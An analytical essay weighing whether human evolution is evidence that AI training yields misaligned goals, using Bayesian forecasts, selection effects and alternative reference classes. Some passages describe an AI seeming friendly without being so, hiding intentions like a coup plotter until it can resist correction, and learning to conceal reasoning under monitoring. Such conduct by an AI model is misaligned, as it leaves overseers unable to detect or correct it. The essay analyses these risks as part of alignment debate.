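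The taste for sugar illustrates their point. A genome can build a detector for sweetness and connect it to pleasure, but it cannot intervene when a particular child eats too many sweets. Developers who notice a model doing something similar can stop rewarding the behavior. Pope gives much the same answer in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*: "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". A commenter replies that this seems to assume developers are aiming for alignment.

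Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that early humans needed to look like good friends to one another. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so making people really friendly was a simple way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent also favours simple solutions, but less strongly than natural selection does, and it can store huge numbers of separate conversational patterns in a network. The network could therefore learn to sound like a friend in every situation its developers test without being one.

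These arguments concern control over a network's behavior and control over the mechanisms that produce it. Compared with natural selection, gradient descent gives developers much finer control over what a network does on its training examples. This supports Barnett and colleagues' argument in situations similar to those examples. But gradient descent adjusts the network based on its outputs, and different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs. More such mechanisms are possible in a network with greater capacity, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares' argument.

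Natural selection and AI training also differ in what the system being shaped can understand. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not vary in how much they cared about it, and natural selection could not favor those who cared more. Language models have the concepts that their developers care about. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay that is hopeful about alignment, points out that Claude Opus 4.5 could give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness on request. This removes one obstacle to instilling the right goal, but the essay acknowledges that a model may understand a value without acting on it. Ancestral humans did understand what grandchildren were, yet they did not evolve a single-minded desire for them, which would have come close to a desire for fitness.

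### From one case to billions

If natural selection is the wrong comparison, the obvious replacement is the learning each person does in a lifetime. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like this learning than like natural selection, because it too acts directly on the connections that produce behaviour. They write that "you do get what you train for" when, for example, a child grows up in a culture where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral, since the child will almost certainly come to think so too.

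This choice also changes the number of cases. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, objects to Yudkowsky's statement in item 16 that human evolution is the only case we know about. The brain's reward system reinforces whatever thoughts and actions came before a reward such as food or affection. Each person's values develop through this process and end up different from reward itself. Turner counts that as a failure of inner alignment and says it has happened "billions of times in slightly different learning setups". He considers these cases far more informative than evolution because human learning, like AI training, makes many small local updates in response to rewards and predictions.

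Pope once gave human learning roughly 60% of the weight as evidence about AI, evolution 4%, and everything else, including economics and machine learning results, 36%. He later moved much of that weight to machine learning results.

Human learning is stronger evidence than evolution for Yudkowsky's narrow claim that training on a criterion doesn't produce a mind that pursues it. Pope describes a button that would give a person the greatest possible reward but kill someone they love. Most people would refuse to press it, although pressing it would maximise the signal that trained them. It may seem odd that people who are optimistic about AI rely on human learning, since it has produced billions of these alignment failures.

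Turner and Pope find this reassuring. Nobody should want an AI that cares only about its own reward, because it would have no reason to care about people. They would rather use reward as a tool for shaping good values. Human values also tend to follow sensibly from past experience. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and Pope doubts that great power would change this.

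The billions of cases are less independent than they sound, though, because everyone has roughly the same kind of brain. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the effective number of observations, where *n* is the number of cases and *ρ* is the correlation between them:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, 8 billion people provide about as much evidence as 10 independent cases, and adding more people would barely raise that number. We can learn a lot from human lives about how upbringing affects someone with a human brain, but much less about how training affects something without one.

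Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of their book's online supplement. They suggest that people feel sympathy partly because the brain uses itself as a model of other brains, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. A language model has no human body and did not start out with a humanlike brain, so it must learn about human pain in some other way. On their view, upbringing and culture produce decent people only because of how they interact with our particular brains. Even then, the results are less regular than the moneylending example suggests. Children in slaveholding societies mostly learned to accept slavery, yet some of those societies later turned against it, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute partly to the Christian belief that God made everyone equal.

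AI developers, however, can choose what to reward, which favours the optimists. A person's basic rewards are largely fixed, and some of them encourage cruelty or cheating. The essay on selective breeding therefore also compares AI training with the domestication of dogs. It considers breeding a better match than natural selection, and a useful supplement to the comparison with human learning, which leaves out this choice of rewards. Breeders chose which animals would reproduce, and dogs now have a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

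However, breeders control only what they can observe, and traits can escape notice. Tigers' prey, for example, cannot easily tell orange from green, so natural selection produced an animal that is well hidden from deer but bright orange to a human eye. Developers may likewise miss some of what their training produces. The essay's author also doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since it might build a world full of happy dogs and ideal owners, with no place for actual people.

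Within-lifetime learning therefore gives more reason for hope than evolution does, but less than advocates of the comparison suggest. It shows that training can reliably produce values other people can live with, but only in one kind of brain and among people who rarely gain much power over everyone else.

### Many goals, one training record

Defenders of the evolutionary argument can accept most of this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that there will be no simple, predictable link between what developers train an AI to do and what it ends up wanting. That alone would not show that everyone dies because, as they write, the danger would come only from fools if every problem showed up early and had an easy solution. They add that some problems will be hard to notice or fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its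 goals or built new AIs.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises their core argument as the claim that even someone who knows which process shaped a mind, whether evolution or AI training, can predict little about its goals once its circumstances change. In both cases, many different goals could have produced the same record of good performance, so you cannot tell from the record which of them a system has.

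The book's online material includes an example that doesn't mention evolution. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, or instead about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these would get the barn painted in training, but they would lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much more capable.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes this passage in a reply to the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose review of the book listed several ways evolution differs from reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward). Harms points out that the barn argument holds even if every item on the list is correct, but he also goes through each item.

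Bentham's Bulldog argues that natural selection favoured fitness and never favoured organisms that explicitly cared about fitness. Harms replies that the same is true of reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour and has no direct access to beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog also asks what the AI equivalent of liking sex would be, and Harms suggests politeness, refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, telling people what they want to hear and ending answers with a question. All of these correlate with good performance in training, but none would be good for a powerful AI to value for its own sake.

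Harms concedes more about foresight. Developers can anticipate new situations and train for them, which natural selection could not do, and he calls this an important difference with "some hope in it". But he doubts that they will anticipate enough of them. He imagines a human mind, running on a computer, that has altered itself to want only to work as an accountant. Almost nothing in a language model's training prepares it for such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms.

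A thought experiment from the same debate supports him. In it, an intelligent designer, rather than natural selection, chooses human drives on the African savannah. She gives people a taste for sugar so that they will eat well and an urge to explore so that they will learn about their surroundings. Both choices are sensible and she tests them carefully, but she would probably still be surprised by ice cream, video games, and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Here the designer represents AI developers and learning within a lifetime represents training, so the comparison avoids the objection about the genome. It is also close to how some neuroscientists see the brain. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many specialised training signals, which teach different parts of the cortex what an animal needs to learn.

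The barn argument also has a gap, because the number of goals that fit the training record does not show how likely each one is. Training does not pick among them at random, and there is a good deal of evidence that neural networks tend towards simple solutions. The countless stranger goals may not matter if caring about the right thing is the simplest way to perform well, but they matter a great deal if some proxy is simpler, as Yudkowsky expects. Human evolution cannot settle which is simpler, because what counts as simple differs between natural selection and gradient descent. A small genetic change may set off a very complicated process of growth and learning, whereas a network has to carry out whatever it learns in a limited number of steps.

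Making the comparison more abstract also means that fewer details of human evolution can be carried over to AI. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* accepts evolution as a good illustration that a system trained on some reward need not want that reward or even know what it is, but adds that other examples would serve as well. Yudkowsky's premise that the mismatch appears late, after intelligence has become general, is a detail of human evolution. To apply it to AI, he needs a closer resemblance than the defence provides, or a separate argument.

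### Long chains of reasoning

Pope set out his conditions in 2023, before reasoning models became common. These models write out a long series of reasoning steps before they answer. In the simplest form of their training, a program checks the final answer, and gradient descent strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct one. During an attempt, the model may try one approach and switch to another if it fails. What it worked out is normally lost when the attempt ends.

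Some models can learn in context, which means they pick things up from the text in front of them without changing their parameters. Training such a model looks more like evolution than older methods of training did. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly predicts that evolution may become the better analogy if future systems do a lot of learning how to learn.

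The resemblance is still partial. A chain of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) has about 12,000 times fewer steps than the number of updates Pope estimates for one human generation. Gradient descent also adjusts the same parameters that produced the reasoning, while natural selection cannot directly adjust a brain. And a model begins this stage of training with detailed knowledge of human values from predicting human text, whereas a newborn has to learn almost everything.

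Pope's condition about supervision is harder to assess. Developers can read a model's reasoning and could penalise signs of bad intentions, but this may teach the model to hide them. Bentham's Bulldog therefore recommends leaving the reasoning out of the reward, so that it remains an accurate record of the model's intentions. Developers who follow this advice can still inspect the model, but their training signal then depends only on results, as in natural selection.

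Longer tasks would narrow the gap in the number of steps. It would be a larger change if AI agents saved notes for later agents, because they could then pass on discoveries without gradient descent. In Pope's account, human abilities outpaced natural selection because people passed on discoveries in a similar way.

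## How much can a single observed case support?

Even if natural selection closely resembled AI training, it would still be only one case. That is enough to show that an optimised mind can end up with the wrong goals. But a person's estimate of how likely this is for AI also depends on what they believed before looking at the case.

### Existence proofs and counterexamples

If natural selection produced people whose goals differ from what it selects for, such a mismatch is possible. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this but denies that evolution supports anything stronger. Levy, in *Case Studies*, compares a case that merely illustrates a theory to an existence proof in mathematics, which shows that at least one object of some kind exists but not how common such objects are. Similarly, one lottery win shows that a ticket can win but gives no reason to expect that the next one will.

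A single case can also refute a universal rule. In item 16, Yudkowsky attacks the rule that heavy training on a simple criterion is sufficient to produce a mind that pursues it. According to Levy, one case can falsify a claim of this form if researchers have measured the case with little error. His example is the theory that democracies never go to war with each other. One clear war between democracies would badly damage the theory, so political scientists have examined the borderline cases closely. Most of these studies concluded that one of the countries was not a democracy or that the conflict was not a war.

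People who deny that humans are misaligned defend the rule about training in a similar way, by reclassifying the counterexample. Another defence is to narrow the rule to gradient descent, which excludes human evolution, but the narrower rule would need its own evidence. Few optimists rely on a rule that allows no exceptions, though. Someone who thinks that training usually works can accept one exception and change their view very little.

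### From one failure to a forecast

Let *p* be the proportion of cases that end in misalignment when an outer optimiser produces a general intelligence. Nobody knows *p*, so a forecaster has to spread belief over all the values from 0 to 1, and this spread is called the prior. After one observed case of misalignment, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of *p* by that value, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

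The simplest prior gives every value of *p* equal weight. After one failure, the weight is proportional to *p*, and rescaling makes it 2*p*. The forecast for the next case is the average of *p* under these weights:

∫ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3, taken from 0 to 1

The same calculation for *f* failures in *n* cases gives (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. With one failure in one case, it gives about 67%. With no cases, it gives 50%, so most of the 67% comes from the prior.

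A more flexible family of priors, written Beta(*a*, *b*), gives each value a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). The numbers *a* and *b* act roughly like counts of imaginary earlier failures and successes, and Beta(1, 1) is the equal-weight prior. Before any evidence, the forecast is *a* / (*a* + *b*). A failure multiplies the weights by *p*, which has the same effect as adding 1 to *a*, so the forecast becomes

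(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a forecast of 10%. Anna's prior is Beta(1, 9) and Ben's is Beta(0.1, 0.9). After one failure, they disagree:

Anna: (1 + 1) / (1 + 9 + 1) = 2 / 11 ≈ 18%

Ben: (0.1 + 1) / (0.1 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.1 / 2 = 55%

Anna gave only a 0.2% chance to a failure rate above one half. Ben gave an 8% chance to a rate that high, but he also thought it 62% likely that the rate was below 1 in 100. He expected such cases to go mostly one way, roughly as they would under a law, but was unsure which way. Seeing one failure makes him abandon most of his belief in a tiny rate, because a failure would be very unlikely if the rate were tiny.

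If *m* is the starting forecast and *s* is the sum of *a* and *b*, the new forecast can also be written as

(*s* × *m* + 1) / (*s* + 1)

This is a weighted average of the old forecast and 100%, in which the single case has a weight of 1 / (*s* + 1). The weight is one eleventh for Anna and one half for Ben. Someone who had started with a 10% chance that such processes always fail and a 90% chance that they never do would go to 100%.

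So far the forecast is for another process with the same failure rate as natural selection, and AI training may not be one. Let *r* be the probability that it is. If it isn't, the human case is no guide and the forecast for AI stays at 10%. With *r* = 0.2, Ben's forecast for AI is

0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 10% = 19%

and Anna's is 12%. Observing the failure doesn't change *r*, because Ben gave natural selection a 10% chance of failing whether or not AI training shares its rate. The table shows how the two quantities combine for people who start at 10%.

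| Sum of *a* and *b* | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Anna) | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 1 (Ben) | 55% | 33% | 19% |
| 0.1 (close to a strict law) | 92% | 51% | 26% |

With *r* = 0.2, the forecast could not exceed 28%, even for a believer in a strict law. The model is crude because it treats the resemblance as all or nothing, but it helps locate the disagreement. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives theoretical grounds for expecting the human result to recur, and says the same dynamic should apply to both natural selection and gradient descent. In the model, this means a high starting forecast, a small *s* and a large *r*. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues for a small *r*, because learning within a lifetime is so much faster than genetic change.

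They also disagree about whether the case was a failure. Cannell counts it as a success, and after a success the forecast becomes *a* / (*a* + *b* + 1). That would take Anna from 10% to 9% and Ben from 10% to 5%. After a failure, Anna's forecast would be 18% and Ben's would be 55%. The dispute over whether humans are aligned with natural selection therefore affects Ben's forecast much more than Anna's.

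In item 15, Yudkowsky complains that readers give little weight to the one relevant data point. In this model, a reader who starts with a large *s* or a small *r* can do that without making any mistake in reasoning. These starting values are beliefs about how optimisation works, so Yudkowsky is right that such a reader is using an inside view, but so is a reader who starts with a small *s* and a large *r*. The lack of other cases leaves nothing to correct a bad prior, and it doesn't make this case more informative.

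### One inhabited planet

Astrobiologists have a similar problem with the origin of life. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable, and many people have taken this as evidence that life arises easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how strong that evidence is.

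They assume that life arises at random at a constant rate, λ, per billion years, so that the chance of it having arisen after a time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). They also allow for the time that intelligence takes to evolve. Nobody would be here to ask the question if life had begun too late to leave that time. So the relevant probability is that life began as early as it did, given that it began early enough for people to exist now:

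(1 − e^(−λ*A*)) / (1 − e^(−λ*B*))

Here *A* is the time that life took to appear and *B* is the longest it could have taken. In an optimistic version of their model, *A* is 0.2 billion years and *B* is 3 billion. If λ is very large, the probability is close to 1. If λ is very small, life was equally likely to begin at any point in the window, so the probability is 0.2 / 3, or 1 in 15, however small λ gets. An early start is therefore at most about 15 times as likely if life arises easily as it is if life arises with difficulty. In Spiegel and Turner's more conservative versions, it is only 1.1 times as likely.

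They then tried three priors. When they treated all rates up to 1,000 as equally likely, they found that life arises easily. When they treated all average waiting times as equally likely, they found that it hardly ever arises. The evidence made almost no difference to either answer. It had more effect under the prior they prefer, which spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude. With rates between 0.001 and 1,000, this prior gives a 50% chance that λ is below 1, and the early start of life lowered that to about 12%. But extending the range downwards makes very low rates more believable again, and nobody knows how low the range should go.

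Later work supports them. Balbi and Lingam (2023) found in *Beyond Mediocrity* that the existence of life on Earth alone sets only weak limits on how improbable life can be, and that the prior influences the result most. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) puts the odds at 3 to 2 that the evolution of intelligence is rare, which is too close to even to settle the question.

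The same work shows what is wrong with relying on the rule of succession. Lineweaver and Davis had concluded that life should not be too rare. In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer (2008) reports that they put the probability of life arising above 13%, with 95% confidence, but he considers the evidence far from conclusive. Spiegel and Turner trace the optimism to a hidden assumption that, before seeing the evidence, every probability of life arising in the first billion years was equally likely.

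The rule of succession makes the same assumption about the failure rate. A forecaster could instead spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from a failure rate of one in a million up to certainty. The starting forecast would then be about 7%, and one failure would raise it to 50%. Both priors are meant to express complete ignorance, but they give different forecasts both before and after the failure.

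Spiegel and Turner point out, however, that a second, independent origin of life, on Mars for example, would be much stronger evidence than the first. The probability of finding it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which falls towards zero as λ does, so finding it would make very low rates hard to believe. The probability of an alignment failure, *p*, can also fall to zero, so in this respect the human case is more like finding life on Mars than finding it on Earth. That is why it could change Ben's mind so much, but this holds only if people would also have been here to notice a success.

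### What observers were bound to see

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses this kind of problem in a different argument from evolution. Some writers had argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this argument requires intelligence to have been fairly easy to evolve, which its existence on Earth can't show by itself. They imagine one universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence and another where only 1 in 10^1000 do. In both, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

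Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from some group of observers. If the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, all of them live where intelligence evolved, so they can't infer from that fact how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. They can still learn from the presence of traits that observers didn't need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by sound. If it exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, finding it on Earth favours the second possibility by 100 to 1.

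Under the rival self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes it almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because a universe with 10^1000 times as many civilisations contains far more people in our position. Shulman and Bostrom note that some readers will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

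Misaligned goals are more like echolocation than intelligence, because a species doesn't need them to study its own evolution. A species that cared only about its genetic fitness could also have become intelligent and discovered natural selection. Its scholars might have cited their own case as evidence that optimisation produces the intended goals. Since observers could have found either outcome, the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness is real evidence. If such a mismatch arises in either 10% or 90% of intelligent species, observing it in ours favours the 90% figure by 9 to 1.

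The evidence would be weaker if single-minded fitness maximisers seldom took an interest in such questions. Suppose that a misaligned species is *k* times as likely as an aligned one to ask whether its goals match its fitness. Among the species that ask, the proportion that find a mismatch is

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With *k* = 10, this is 53% if the true rate is 10%, and 99% if the true rate is 90%, so the ratio falls from 9:1 to less than 2:1. Nobody knows what *k* is, but it is probably not enormous, because fitness maximisers would have practical reasons to do science. The correction also depends on comparing ourselves only with species that ask. The self-indication assumption instead weights each possible rate by the number of species in our position. That number is proportional to *p* whatever the value of *k*, so the ratio returns to 9:1.

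The selection effect is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's premise about lateness. If the first intelligent humans had lost all interest in raising children, they would have died out, leaving no one to study the question. Any civilisation that looks back will therefore find that such a severe mismatch either came late or has not yet happened.

Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's illustration of how misleading such timings can be. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. Even a lock that would take a million years on average takes only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts, much like any other lock that would normally take far longer than an hour. If we can only observe a history in which every step succeeded, we learn little about how difficult each step was from how long it took. In the same way, the late arrival of the human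 mismatch is weak evidence that a mismatch in AI would also arrive late. It is still some evidence, because a mild mismatch could have appeared early without killing anyone off.

The effect also weakens Cannell's argument. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts it as a success that human intelligence did not reduce the species' fitness to zero. But a species whose intelligence did so would not be around to report it, however common that outcome is. The growth of the human population to billions is better evidence for him, because a much smaller population could also have included people asking whether evolution had succeeded.

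To get around the problem, Shulman and Bostrom look for abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses have good memories and use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Humans could have existed to observe this even if octopuses weren't clever, so octopus intelligence suggests that some of the steps towards intelligence are not extremely hard. For misalignment, the equivalent would be a second species on Earth that had independently become as intelligent as humans. There isn't one, possibly because, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, the first species to reach that level tends to prevent others from following. If so, most civilisations would have only their own case to study.

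### Is human evolution a crucial case?

The forecasting procedure that Flyvbjerg designed for construction projects needs many past cases, but he has also defended generalising from a single one. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, Flyvbjerg (2006) argues that whether this works depends on the case and on how the researcher chose it. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. The clinic picked a workplace that had followed all the safety rules, rather than taking a random sample of workplaces. Damage there would mean that less careful workplaces probably had the same problem.

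The political scientist Harry Eckstein called a case crucial if a theory seemed especially likely or unlikely to succeed in it. Levy explains that reasoning from such cases is implicitly Bayesian, because a case's weight depends on what people expected beforehand. If a theory succeeds where it seemed least likely to, our confidence in it should rise a great deal. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the lyric "if I can make it there I can make it anywhere". Our confidence should fall just as sharply if the theory fails where it seemed most likely to succeed. The expected results, success in an easy case or failure in a hard one, should change our minds only slightly.

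Levy's example is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. One theory of foreign policy treats a government as a single rational decision maker, and it should work best in an international crisis. Yet many of its predictions about the missile crisis were wrong, and theories about bureaucratic routines and internal politics did better. The same finding in an ordinary budget dispute would not have been surprising.

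Human evolution is a crucial case against alignment only if natural selection was unusually likely to give humans the goal it optimised for. Yudkowsky gives some reason to think it was when he says natural selection optimised our ancestors for one simple criterion and nothing else. If so much optimisation on such a simple criterion did not make people care about it, a shorter process with a vaguer criterion might seem even less likely to work.

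Other features made natural selection unusually likely to fail. It had to work through a small genome, on creatures with no concept of fitness, and nobody was inspecting the results. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that genes could not possibly specify an adult who would want something as abstract as fitness in every environment. If so, failure was the expected result, and the essay calls it "extremely weak evidence" about what happens when developers train a network directly. On this view, human evolution is like a workplace that broke every safety rule, and the clinic would learn little about careful workplaces by finding brain damage there.

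Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg to study how urban planning fares against political power. Rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark, so he reasoned that if it gave way in Aalborg, it would probably give way everywhere. Halfway through the study, he realised that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much more powerful than its counterparts elsewhere. He had missed this because there was far less research on local power than on local planning. Since Aalborg was extreme in both respects, he could not draw the conclusion he had planned.

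Human evolution is a similar mixture, with very strong optimisation and very poor control over the result. It is close to a crucial case against the theory that strong optimisation on a simple criterion is enough by itself. But it is not one against the theory that developers can succeed by combining optimisation with inspection and correction, because natural selection involved no inspection or correction.

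It also falls short of Levy's standards. Levy requires that the theory make fairly precise predictions, that researchers state in advance what would count against it, and that they choose the case for its value as a test. Nobody chose human evolution as a test of Yudkowsky's theory, which is partly an explanation of that case. Yudkowsky introduces the claim that abilities generalise further than alignment as an abstract account of why humans reached the Moon while their goals drifted away from fitness. A case that helped form a theory can't serve as an independent test of it. If Ben had reached his 55% by thinking about human evolution and then updated on it again, he would be counting one case twice when he arrived at 2.1 / 3, or 70%.

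A detailed study of a single case can test a theory on more than one prediction. Flyvbjerg quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who once dismissed single-case studies as nearly worthless. Campbell later came to think that a theory about one culture also makes predictions about dozens of its other features, and that a careful researcher drops the theory if most of those predictions are wrong. Researchers could test a theory of how people came to care about proxies for fitness in the same way, for instance by checking whether it correctly predicts which drives weakened when conditions changed.

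Such tests would show why the mismatch arose, which affects *r*. If it arose because a small genome can only build crude drives, the human case is a poor guide to gradient descent. If it arose because, as Yudkowsky believes, any limited search finds workable proxies before the intended goal, the human case is a much better guide.

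## What other past cases are offered instead, and what do they predict?

People who doubt that human evolution is good evidence about AI usually point to other parts of history, most often jumps in economic growth, technologies that became safe as people fixed their faults, and failed prophecies. People who are worried about AI prefer the case of a species that lost out to a more intelligent one.

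### Jumps in economic growth

Robin Hanson's reference class is the rare occasions when growth became many times faster and stayed that way. He counts perhaps four: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he treats each as the start of a long period of steady doubling. He takes the first doubling time from the fossil record of brain sizes and fits the others to estimates of world output.

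| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | Unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times | 9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times | 8 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times | More than 9 |

If the next jump is as large as one of these, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That forecast starts from 6.3 years, the speed that Hanson's model expected industry to reach in the end, although output was then doubling only about every 15 years. In 2008 he wrote a popular version, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which starts from 15 years and assumes a jump of between 60 and 250 times. He gives the result as a week to a month, but the division gives longer times:

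15 years / 250 ≈ 3 weeks

15 years / 60 = 3 months

Growth has also been slower than the model predicted. Its formula implies a doubling of output about every 13 years in the first two decades of this century, but output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Starting from 19 years, the same jumps would give a doubling time of one to four months, still far shorter than any in economic history.

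Hanson thinks the most likely cause of the next jump is a machine that can do most human mental work. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap artificial workers would affect the whole economy, whereas even a revolution in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of the American economy. Firms could also copy such workers far faster than parents can raise children. He is less sure about the date. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the jump is already overdue. If it lasts for as many as animal brains did, the jump will come around 2075.

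The class is very small, and the evidence about its older members is poor. Economists worked out early world output from population, and only two population estimates in Hanson's data cover the time before 10,000 BC. He doesn't treat the pattern as a law, either. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he gives a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series will not continue roughly as it has. (Yudkowsky objects that the causes of growth will themselves change once machines do the thinking.)

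David Roodman, an economist, uses much the same history but fits a smooth acceleration to it, with no separate periods. At its simplest, his model makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, *y*:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, which is the length of the first one multiplied by

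1 / (1 − 0.683) ≈ 3.15

If the first doubling is the one that began in 2000 and took 19 years, output becomes infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks and was fitted to data going back to 10,000 BC, puts the median date at 2047. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he suggests that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look. He thinks growth may increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the human system may collapse.

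An earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same sort of curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve matched the past very well, but population growth then slowed as people chose to have smaller families.

In the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman writes that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may give no more insight than informal argument. He also reports that the economy in 1820 was somewhat larger than his smooth model would predict, which fits Hanson's picture of separate jumps a little better. Roodman and Hanson both forecast how fast the world will change, but their forecasts don't indicate what goals the machines behind the change would have.

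### Technologies that engineers repaired

Barnett and colleagues appeal to a much larger class of past cases. People normally make a technology safe by releasing a version, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it in the next one. Cars, planes and electricity all became much safer this way. They add the language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became far easier to control even though OpenAI never found a general solution to alignment. It released each model, noticed problems and patched them. On this view, AI will have many faults, possibly including bad goals, and developers will correct them as they find them.

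The usual reply is that people can fix a technology after it fails only if they survive the failure. After an air crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and the manufacturer can alter all the aircraft still flying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would not be possible with superintelligent AI, because an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and later strong enough to do both. Developers can test their methods only while the AI is weak, but the methods have to work on the first attempt once it is strong.

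Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They see a wide range between a powerless system and one that could take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because nobody could easily switch it off, but it could not wipe out humanity. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent. This might eventually produce people who could defeat everyone else, but society would have many generations to notice problems and adjust.

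Many stages help only if early failures resemble the ones that would matter later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which would turn on their owners once fully grown, whether they had grown quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how they would behave. But military coups do happen, and they raise the same difficulty. An officer who plans to seize power has a strong reason to look loyal while he is still gathering support, so a government that watches only his conduct finds nothing to correct.

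But many plotters misjudge when to act, and a failed coup makes a government more alert. A gradual increase in AI abilities should likewise produce some systems that act too early or hide their intentions badly. This is a good reason to prefer gradual progress, and it makes Barnett and colleagues' reference class somewhat relevant even to an AI that conceals its goals. The history of cars can't show whether developers would then find the real cause or merely train away the visible sign.

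The record of past technologies is also less reassuring than the usual examples suggest. Cars and planes come to mind because they are still in use, partly because engineers managed to make them safe. Passenger airships fell out of use, so they come to mind less easily. Some harms also lasted a long time even though people survived and could correct them. Leaded petrol, for example, poisoned children for decades. Nobody has compiled a full list of technologies and their outcomes, so there is no base rate in Flyvbjerg's sense, only a general impression that things tend to improve.

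A company can use lawyers and lobbyists to resist correction, while a car does nothing to prevent a recall, so Microsoft is a more relevant example than the aeroplane. But Microsoft belongs to a different reference class, powerful organisations, which have a much more mixed record of submitting to correction.

### Prophecies that failed

A third group of sceptics compares the people warning about AI with people who made similar predictions in the past. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes an argument by a LessWrong user called taw, who classed belief in a coming "singularity" with other beliefs in the arrival of a new world, good or evil. Taw gave that class a success rate of 0%. It includes the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel and the beliefs of many later sects, and the 1960 population forecast could also belong to it. If the AI forecast belongs in this class,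 it will almost certainly fail too.

No one has counted the cases in this class, and the 0% success rate depends on how the class is described. A class of "warnings of great harm" would include the warnings about tobacco, and its success rate would be well above zero. A class of "predictions that life will carry on much as before" would also have many failures, since farming and industry both radically changed how people lived. Some warnings also fail because people act on them. The worst predictions about the ozone layer did not come true, largely because governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it.

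Past predictions of human extinction were guaranteed a 0% success rate, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The same selection effect makes the early history of life on Earth hard to interpret, and here it means the failures provide almost no evidence about whether such predictions are reliable. Failures do still count against prophets who predicted something survivable, such as a golden age.

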